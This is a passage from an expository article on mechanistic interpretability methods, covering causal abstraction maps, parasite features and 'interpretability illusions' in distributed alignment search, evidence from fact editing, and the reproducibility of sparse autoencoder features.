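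This position is consistent, but it means that saying a network "implements" an algorithm conveys very little. In the theorem, the match follows from the fact that the network gives the right answers and a few general facts about its size and layers. Anyone who knows those things learns nothing more about the network from being told that it implements a given algorithm. Geiger and colleagues would partly agree, since they add that a true claim of this kind may explain little. They expect that only maps that fit how the network works will help predict its behaviour on new inputs.

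### Which maps should researchers allow?

If a researcher permits only some maps, an algorithm can fail to match, so a successful match is informative. But any such limit is an assumption about how the network encodes information. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but without that restriction they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

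Linearity is the most common limit. One argument for it is that later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although some variables need several dimensions. Some smaller networks do encode variables non-linearly. When researchers trained small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) to repeat a list of symbols, the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as a magnitude. One line through activation space therefore held the same symbol at several positions, and the networks had no single linear subspace for "the third symbol".

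Most researchers have searched for examples in large models with linear methods, so the absence of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the success of rotations closely followed the language model's own accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that rotations sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

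Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. The same question came up for probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. One proposal was to control for how much a probe can memorise, which Arora and colleagues have since done for interventions as well. Other proposals were to report how accuracy rises with complexity, to measure the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors, and to train probes without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate never produced a solution.

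The researcher has to choose the size of the penalty, because nothing in the network determines which size is correct, and that choice can change which algorithm wins. Suppose algorithm X has an IIA of 0.80 with a rotation, while algorithm Y has an IIA of 1.00 but needs a reversible network with eight layers. If we deduct 0.02 for each layer, Y wins by 0.84 to 0.80, but if we deduct 0.03, X wins by 0.80 to 0.76.

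The size of the penalty does not always matter. In the networks whose algorithm was known, that algorithm scored higher with a rotation and at least about as high with a reversible network, so it would come first or tie whatever the penalty. Researchers could plot IIA against complexity and favour an algorithm only if it scores at least as high as the others at every level of complexity. They would still have to choose how to measure complexity, since the number of layers in a reversible network is only one of many options.

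Knowledge of the subject matter can also limit which maps are allowed. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper from 2025, argues that the almost unlimited choice of maps makes causal claims hard to reproduce and generalise. It proposes using linguistic theory to state in advance which maps are acceptable, in a form that experiments can refute, and gives case studies from the sounds of language and the structure of words. For SUBJECT NUMBER, one such limit might be that a single map has to work for "keys", "children" and "those sheep", because grammar treats all three as plural.

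One advantage of this kind of limit is that researchers did not invent it to make their own explanation succeed. It is still an assumption about the network, which may have learned to produce the right verbs without grouping words as linguists do. If no map satisfies the limit, either the network lacks the variable or the theory is a poor guide to this network, and the failure alone does not show which. The approach also does not help much with "truthful" or "helpful", because no comparable theory exists for them.

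### Changes that leave an explanation intact

The proposals so far limit the maps a researcher may use to find an explanation. Another question is which maps leave an explanation intact once it has been found. This matters because two training runs of the same method often return the same information in different coordinates, and the explanation ideally should not depend on which run the researcher used.

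*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) answers this question for explanations in which each high-level variable corresponds to a block, or group of coordinates. Some methods can provably recover each block as a whole but not the individual coordinates inside it, a property called block identifiability. For example, if SUBJECT NUMBER occupies a block of eight coordinates, two runs may recover the same block but describe it with different sets of eight numbers.

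They prove that two kinds of change preserve every explanation built on the blocks. One can transform the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, including non-linear ways, and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of where each block has gone. Any other change destroys at least one possible explanation built on the blocks.

Their example of an unsafe change uses two bits, X1 and X2, each its own block. The new variables are Y1, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and Y2, which equals X2. No information is lost, but setting X1 to 0 now means setting Y1 to the value of Y2 rather than to a fixed value. The translation between the B circuit and the D circuit mixes two variables in the same way, so it is also unsafe if B1 and B2 are separate blocks. The theorem thus gives a precise sense in which those circuits differ.

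An unsafe change can still leave a particular explanation intact. Suppose a block contains two bits and the high-level variable records only whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever some bit in another block is 1 mixes the two blocks, but it never changes whether the two bits in the first block differ.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept the five that reconstructed new data accurately, the reference and four others. They changed a concept in the reference network by editing the block that represented it, then carried the edit over to the other four with maps fitted block by block. The normalised error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for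 ordinary reconstruction in those four networks. The experiment illustrates the theorem under favourable conditions, because the design of the networks matched the way the researchers had generated the data, and they used the known concept values to label the blocks.

The result does not rule out the map from the triviality proof, in which a single coordinate encodes the whole sentence. A researcher could treat that map's coordinates as the blocks, and every safe change would then preserve the resulting explanation as faithfully as it would preserve a sensible one. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and the explanation as given, and list recovering them from data as an open problem.

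## Does a successful intervention show that the model uses the variable?

The map in the triviality proof encodes a whole sentence as one number, and a researcher can exclude it by permitting only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that this restriction is not enough. A linear map can connect information that the network holds but does not use for the task to a direction that changes its output. They call the resulting variable a parasite feature. Swapping its value has the predicted effect, even though the network never makes that connection when it runs normally.

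### A subject's gender and the verb's number

Suppose a researcher proposes that a language model uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. A competent model uses "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so one would expect interchange interventions to refute the proposal.

Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a network that handles grammatical number correctly. The neuron's activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. An invented example with two activations shows how this neuron can still appear to control the verb. Let g be the neuron's activation and n an activation that the network uses to choose the verb. The network gives "are" if n is above 1 and "is" if n is below −1. The subjects "man" and "woman" are both singular,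 so n is −2 for both, and (g, n) is (−1, −2) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman".

Here g is a discriminative direction, which means that readings along it divide the sentences into two separate groups, in this case by gender. And n is a steering direction, because moving far enough along it determines the verb. Now take the linear map that re-expresses (g, n) as

(g, n − 2g)

In the new coordinates, "man" is (−1, 0) and "woman" is (1, −4). Swapping the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0). To turn this back into activations, we keep g at 1 and add 2g to the second coordinate, so n becomes 2 and the network gives "are". The opposite swap takes n to −6, and the network gives "is". The researcher predicted both results.

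The neuron still affects nothing. The swap changed g while holding n − 2g fixed, which required changing n as well, and the change in n changed the verb. The connection between gender and the verb therefore comes from the map.

A rotation would have failed in this example. When a rotation picks out one direction, the swap reads and writes along that same direction, and it can add at most 1 to n here, at an angle of 45 degrees. That would turn "man" into (0, −1), which is not enough to produce "are". The linear map reads only from g but writes along (1, 2), so it adds 2 to n for every unit of difference in gender.

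### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions:

- The network has a steering direction for the output.
- It has a discriminative direction for the property of the input, and the two directions do not lie along the same line.
- Within each group of inputs, the readings along the discriminative direction are close together compared with how far the activations lie from the steering thresholds.

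The last condition ensures that a single multiplying factor can change the verb when the subjects' genders differ and leave it alone when they match. In the example, the factor must exceed 1.5 to move n from −2 to above 1 when the gender readings differ by 2. If real activations for masculine subjects varied a little around −1, too large a factor would turn this variation into a change of verb. With a factor of 2, readings within each gender may differ by up to 0.5 without changing the verb.

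A similar theorem holds for rotations, but with stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify anything, so the gap between the two groups has to be large from the start. If the values of g in the example were −3.5 and 3.5, a rotation would work too.

None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions, which may lie at right angles and concern unrelated properties. However, the proof also seems to require that the network's unaltered answers match the high-level model's, because for swaps between inputs of the same group it shows only that the activations do not cross a threshold. The gender proposal fails this requirement because the network gives "is" after "The woman next to the counter" without any intervention. Comparing the ordinary outputs would therefore be enough to reject it. Sutter and colleagues regard this case as harmless because no researcher would propose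 it, and they see the real danger in a proposal that gives all the right answers.

### Gender in Pythia-1b, and carrying the one in Llama 3.1-8B

The experiments used maps only slightly more expressive than the usual rotation. Each map first rotates all the activations and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. The intervention swaps the value of one of those two coordinates.

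Sutter and colleagues first tried the gender proposal on Pythia-1b, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on 50 others. The new maps made a subject's gender control the number of the verb across many layers, most strongly in layer 4, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best log odds-ratio was 2.83 with the new maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT2-medium, rotations did slightly better, at 2.53 compared with 2.46. A value of 2.5 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other form by about 12. So using only rotations may not prevent misleading results, although Sutter and colleagues leave open why rotations did so well in GPT2-medium.

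To find out what the map in Pythia-1b had done, they moved test sentences to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the preferred verb changed. The sentences formed two groups by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the perpendicular diagonal. As a control, they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, with "key" and "keys". In this case, the singular sentences already lay in the region where the network gives singular verbs, and the plural sentences lay in the plural region, so a single direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb.

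The more realistic case is two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1-8B gets right over 99% of the time. The MIB benchmark suggested that the model might add the last digits, add the first digits, and use a third variable for whether to carry the one. For example, 27 + 64 is 91 and needs a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the answer should drop by 10 to 81. Earlier tests with rotations had failed to find this variable. The new maps found it, most successfully in layer 20, and a researcher might well have concluded that the rotations had been too simple.

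But the plane looked like the one for gender. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, and the answer went up or down by 10 along the other. Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same method could make the carry change the answer by other amounts, using every whole number from 1 to 9. For each number, the swaps gave the requested answer in at least 96.6% of cases. For example, changing the carry could turn 91 into 88. Carrying the one doesn't add 3, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries the one in this subspace.

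They also removed the plane from the activations in layer 20 and let the model finish the sums. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. Removing the plane they had found therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than removing a random one, but the difference is about three sums in a thousand. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that had lost the information about the carry should make far more mistakes.

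Sutter and colleagues warn that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove, so a small drop is strong evidence that the subspace is unused but not proof. The drop could also be small because the model had already used the information, adding in the carry before layer 20. None of this shows that the model has no carry variable, because it might represent the carry non-linearly or somewhere else.

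Testing on new inputs might not have exposed these variables. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map that let the topic of a review control its sentiment, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". They tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in training. The swap still raised the probability of the intended word relative to the other by a factor of about 37. The map had learned a connection that holds for new words but that the model does not use to judge a review.

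### The dispute over "illusions"

Researchers had already argued about a similar effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden activations, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes a small network that outputs the number it is given. Its hidden units h1 and h3 each hold the input, and h2 is always 0. The output is h3 plus twice h2, so the number reaches the output only through h3. Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, exactly as if we had swapped h3. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of h1, and the swap writes half of that difference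 into h2. The paper calls the result an interpretability illusion because the swap activates a pathway that is dormant in every normal run.

They found the effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the drink. The variable is whether the recipient's name comes first or second. An earlier study had found that components in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and that components in later layers read it. The MLP of layer 8, a small network between these two groups, contributes little to the task, according to that study. It computes 3,072 hidden activations and condenses them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

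Makelov and colleagues ran DAS in both places and measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses.

| What they swapped | Hidden activations of the MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
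| Everything at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every check and is closely aligned with the direction to which the later components are most sensitive. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and replacing the entire MLP does not help the swap at all. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, it still contained a direction with an even stronger effect. It is hard to see how such a direction could be evidence of what the trained MLP does.

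Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They expect such directions to be common but regard them as facts about how a network represents information. They also point out that h3, which Makelov and colleagues treated as the obviously correct direction in their copying network, would count as an illusion by the same test. Removing the part of h3 that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

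But the counterexample depends on the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) being shorter than one unit. If we first rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the swap gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction between h1 and h2, so it cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in such a simple network, because rotating the hidden activations exchanges the roles of the two directions.

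Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the predicted name. Both points seem fair, but a researcher who relied on IIA would never have accepted this direction. Makelov and colleagues' experiments with facts are more worrying in practice. In those, DAS found directions in MLP layers that changed the answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, while replacing the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect.

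Researchers still disagree about how to describe a layer in which swapping one direction has an effect but swapping the whole layer has none. The layer may carry the variable twice, with opposite effects that cancel out, so that swapping the one direction changes only one copy. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely. The effect persists with random weights, and their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. It would be strange if all of these MLPs were involved in the task. The two sides held similar views, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

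Makelov and colleagues recommend running methods like DAS in the residual stream, because all the information the model has at a token must pass through it. This is sensible, but the parasite features for gender and for the carry were both in the residual stream. Sutter and colleagues see the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. In a parasite feature, the discriminative direction can affect the output, since the network may use it for other purposes, and activations can vary along the steering direction in normal text.

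### A part with more effect than the whole

In both columns of the table, a single direction has a larger effect than the whole site. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest push the output the other way. In the MLP, the single direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole site has an effect of −8%, so if the effects simply added up, the remaining directions would contribute about −55%.

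A direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) can affect a model's answer more than changing the entire input does. In a small model reading a film review, for example, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far. Most of this excess appears to come from the training objective. DAS usually rewards a direction for making the desired output as probable as possible, so the search favours directions whose effect the rest of the activations would normally dampen. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input removed most of the excess.

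This changes how to interpret the scores on *CausalGym*, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. The higher score is not stronger evidence that DAS has isolated the variable, but it doesn't prove an illusion either, because the well-supported direction in the residual stream also scores higher than a whole-state swap.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

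The same inference, from "changing this works" to "this is where the model does it", is common in research on editing facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers of a model that hold a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then changed the fact with a method called ROME, which makes a small adjustment to the weights of one MLP layer. The adjustment adds the product of two vectors to the weight matrix:

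new weights = W + **a** **b**ᵀ

The vector **b** responds to the hidden activations for "Eiffel Tower", and the layer then adds **a** to its output to make the model continue with "Rome". A successful edit does not necessarily show that the layer had stored the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that many studies check their localisation in this way. They object that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best one available, or that edits work better where the localisation is stronger. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues also found that ROME works in layers that supposedly do not hold the fact.

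Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. The match was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the new answer gained almost no probability. An edit can therefore create a new pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. This is fine when the purpose is to change the model, but it is a mistake to treat the edit as evidence about the model before the change.

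In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location by adapting techniques that developers use to align whole models. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

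One example cannot establish this for every edit, but it does show that researchers who report only that an edit worked have left out a comparison with random locations searched with the same effort. The edit is informative if the proposed location does much better than the random ones, but if they do just as well, its success reflects the power of the search.

### Telling a used variable from an imposed one

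These interventions all show that some change to the activations is enough to change the output. To show that the network normally uses the variable, a researcher needs tests that would fail if the connection between the variable and the output came from the map rather than the network.

The simplest test is to swap all the activations at the site, which involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed. In the example above, moving all the activations from "woman" to "man" gives (1, −2) and the verb stays "is", so the gender variable fails the test. But the test works only if the two inputs differ in nothing else that matters to the output. Swapping all the activations from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 in a late layer would probably just give 29, so we would learn nothing about the carry. The output can also stay the same because two effects cancel out.

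Another test is to move the activations along the discriminative direction alone. If g goes from −1 to 1 while n stays at −2, the network still gives "is", so the direction that records gender has no effect of its own. In the control with "key" and "keys", the direction that separates the sentences also changes the verb. This comes closest to a direct test of use, but the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed, as with the two particles on a line. In the coordinates (g, n − 2g), changing the first coordinate while holding the second fixed does change the verb. The natural choice here is to hold fixed everything at right angles to the direction, which assumes that right angles between activations matter to the network's computation.

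Removing a subspace tests whether it is necessary. A large drop in accuracy, compared with removing random subspaces of the same size, would be good evidence that the model needs something in it. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate for the removal or contain the same information. The test also requires that the model can perform the task, so it could not be applied to gender and number.

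The control with the numbers from 1 to 9 is perhaps the most useful, since it tests the method and not just the variable. A researcher uses the method to look for connections that cannot be there and counts how often it appears to find them. The result is objective once someone has listed the impossible connections, but the list depends on that person's view of which things are related.

Sutter and colleagues' definition relies on such a view. A parasite feature joins two directions that are "causally independent", a term they say they use informally. One condition they offer is that the two properties are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, so that a competent model should treat them separately. Few people would dispute that a subject's gender and the number of an English verb meet this condition. But suppose a linear map connects how confident a user sounds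 with whether a model agrees. One researcher might call the variable a parasite, arguing that confidence has nothing to do with truth, while another might conclude that the model defers to confident people. To settle the matter, they would have to move the activations along the direction for confidence alone and see whether the model's agreement changes. Their views about confidence and truth are not enough, because models also learn connections that they shouldn't make.

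## Can an algorithm find the variables without the researcher?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns features from activations without labels, found an "animate plural noun" feature in Pythia-70m. A researcher starting from English grammar would probably have proposed "plural" instead. If an algorithm could find all the variables this way, researchers would not have to think of them first. The LessWrong post predicts that such methods will only move the researcher's choice from the variables to the data and the algorithm. Researchers can check how much this matters by changing the settings and seeing whether the same features come back.

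### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE describes the activations at one site as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list f of feature values, most of which are 0, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ replaces negative values with 0, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the simplest design, training adjusts the weights to minimise

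loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the feature values, so it pushes most of them to 0. Neither term depends on the model's output, so an SAE, like a probe, cannot show what the model uses.

Before training, the researcher has to choose:

- the model, the layer and the site within the layer
- the text that produces the activations, and how much of it to use
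- the dictionary size m, which is the number of features
- the sparsity penalty λ or, in a design called TopK, the number k of features that may be active at once
- the random seed, which determines the starting weights

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. They compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding one of these features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely.

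Besides adding features that a smaller dictionary missed, a larger one may split a broad feature into narrower ones or combine several features into one. Leask and colleagues illustrate combining with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE might learn nine, one for each pairing of colour and shape.

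The loss can be lower when an SAE learns the combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activations for a blue square are their sum. The small SAE uses two features with a value of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. The larger SAE uses a single "blue square" feature. Its direction also has length one, so its value is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the larger one has the lower loss.

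To look for combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature SAE. It split the Albert Einstein feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the Android operating system feature were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

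This is good evidence that many features have parts that make sense to people. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes on their task.

### Different seeds and different amounts of data

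Researchers have no reason to prefer one seed over another, so ideally the choice would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE.

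The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when each had 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30% when each had 131,072 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even after seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary or allowed more features to be active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. SAEs that use the penalty λ were more stable than TopK ones.

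Two features with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so the percentages depend partly on the threshold for counting features as the same. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for another model. The exact threshold probably matters less for the Pythia result, because the similarities there formed two separate groups, one high and one low.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead. It used the same criterion to compare SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of matching features for two SAE designs on the model Gemma-2-2B.

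| Training tokens | Design with penalty λ | BatchTopK, a variant of TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The reconstructions were already fairly close to the large-sample SAE's after 5 million tokens of training, and very close after 25 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well with features that another SAE, trained on more of the same text, does not share. These percentages may even overstate how many features the SAEs share. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights.

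They also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the amount of data grows. But the proof assumes that the best possible SAE is unique apart from the order of its features. If several different sets of features are equally good, more data cannot make the two SAEs converge.

### What stays the same

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than the overlap in Pythia, but the two figures are hard to compare because the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size and a match required only similar decoder directions.

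The stable features, meaning those that came back, were more important than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often and more weakly, so they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less harm to the reconstructions and to the model's predictions. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

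The unstable features tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, and a classifier trained to recognise them in one SAE worked about as well on another, so they were not just noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run covers this region with a different set of directions. Leask and colleagues mention a finding that the names of the weekdays form a circle in GPT-2's activations. Two SAEs could, for example, both cover that circle but divide it at different points.

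If so, the region might be a better candidate for a causal variable than any single feature in it, much as whole blocks are for Zaghw and colleagues. But the region that Gerasimov and colleagues found has an effective dimension of around 60% of the space, which would be 450 to 500 dimensions in a model with 768 activations per token. Two subspaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance, and someone would still have to divide the region into blocks small enough to be meaningful.

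### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this variation is compatible with a fixed set of features. In their theory, the activations for a text x are

f(x) = A z(x)

where each column of A is the direction of one "atomic" feature, and z(x) contains the strengths of these features in the text, at most K of which are above 0. They assume that every combination of K features occurs in some text, with strengths that vary freely, and that one can work out the strengths from the activations. They then prove that no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with K features per text. Nor can any dictionary do so with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K.

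Their informal example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person wants to mention a tree with no sidewalk and needs a second word to cancel the "sidewalk" part. The nine-feature SAE for coloured shapes avoids this problem only because the example breaks the assumption. No shape in it is both red and blue, and colour and shape always come in the same proportion.

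A real SAE has too few features for all the atoms, and it only approximates the activations. Peng and colleagues prove that it should still learn the atoms that are most common in its training text, and that a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for comparison with other texts. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With an older method, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%.

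The theory also predicts that a broad feature which splits in a larger dictionary will return in a still larger one, alongside its narrower versions. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Someone who compared only small and medium dictionaries could wrongly conclude that the broad feature was an artefact of dictionary size.

These results seriously weaken the claim that every choice of dictionary size yields its own features. They do not show that a complete set of atoms exists, because strong and common patterns might persist even if no exact decomposition exists. They also come from embedding models, not models that write text. They do not contradict Paulo and Belrose, who found a lower percentage of shared features in larger dictionaries, because the number of shared features can rise while the percentage falls. For example, if the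 overlap is 50% of 10,000 features and 30% of 30,000, the number of shared features rises from 5,000 to 9,000.

The guarantee requires a suitable sparsity K, although simulations suggest some leeway. The algorithm also can't separate two features that always occur together in the training text. So a researcher can still get the wrong features by choosing the wrong K or the wrong texts.

### Why recovery needs assumptions

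Causal representation learning is the field that asks when an algorithm can recover hidden causal variables from data. It starts from a negative result, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, their case for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, explain with a short piece of algebra. Let r be an encoder, q a decoder and a any invertible function. Then

‖x − q(r(x))‖² = ‖x − q(a(a⁻¹(r(x))))‖²

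because a and its inverse cancel. The encoder that applies r and then a⁻¹ is therefore exactly as good as r, provided that the decoder undoes the change.

Suppose a sound recording contains speech at strength 3 and music at strength 1. One encoder returns these strengths, (3, 1). Another returns their sum and difference, (4, 2), from which its decoder recovers the strengths as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Only the first encoder has separate coordinates for speech and music, but an algorithm can't use reconstruction error to choose between them, however much data it has, because both allow perfect reconstruction of every recording.

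Breaking the tie requires an assumption about the variables or about how the data vary. Even with one, researchers usually hope at most to recover the variables "up to permutation and scaling", which means that each recovered coordinate is one of the true variables multiplied by a constant, in any order. If sentiment changes by −4 and topic by 2, an algorithm might return (1, 8), where the first number is half the change in topic and the second is −2 times the change in sentiment. The order, units and sign are arbitrary, but changing one coordinate still changes only one concept, whereas changing only the sum or only the difference of speech and music changes both.

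### Sentiment and topic

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for a method that learns from pairs of texts. One example pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three of them change. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the activations for the two texts and represents it as a change in as few concepts as possible. Nobody has to specify what the concepts are or which of them changed.

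An invented example with two concepts shows when this works. Sentiment runs from −2 for "awful" to 2 for "wonderful", with "bad" at −1 and "good" at 1. Topic is −1 for food and 1 for film. The last column is a blend, the change in sentiment plus the change in topic.

| Pair | First text | Second text | Sentiment | Topic | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soup was wonderful | The soup was awful | −4 | 0 | −4 |
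| 2 | The soup was wonderful | The film was wonderful | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The soup was wonderful | The film was awful | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | The film was good | The soup was bad | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Sentiment is the blend minus topic, so either sentiment and topic or the blend and topic can describe every change exactly. The sparser description is the one with fewer nonzero numbers. Across the four pairs, sentiment and topic require six and the blend and topic require seven, so the method selects sentiment and topic. The difference comes from pair 2, where only the topic changes.

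Now suppose the data contain only pairs like 3 and 4, in which sentiment and topic always change together. Each description then needs four numbers, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer sentiment to the blend. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn that if every natural change affects both concepts, the method returns a result that doesn't separate them.

The theorem therefore requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first without the second and others change the second without the first. The data can satisfy this even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair. The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, to exclude coincidences. In the table, for example, "sentiment plus twice topic" and "sentiment minus topic" together also need only six numbers, because the first is 0 in pair 3 and the second is 0 in pair 4. A variable with only two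 values, such as SUBJECT NUMBER, does not meet this condition as stated.

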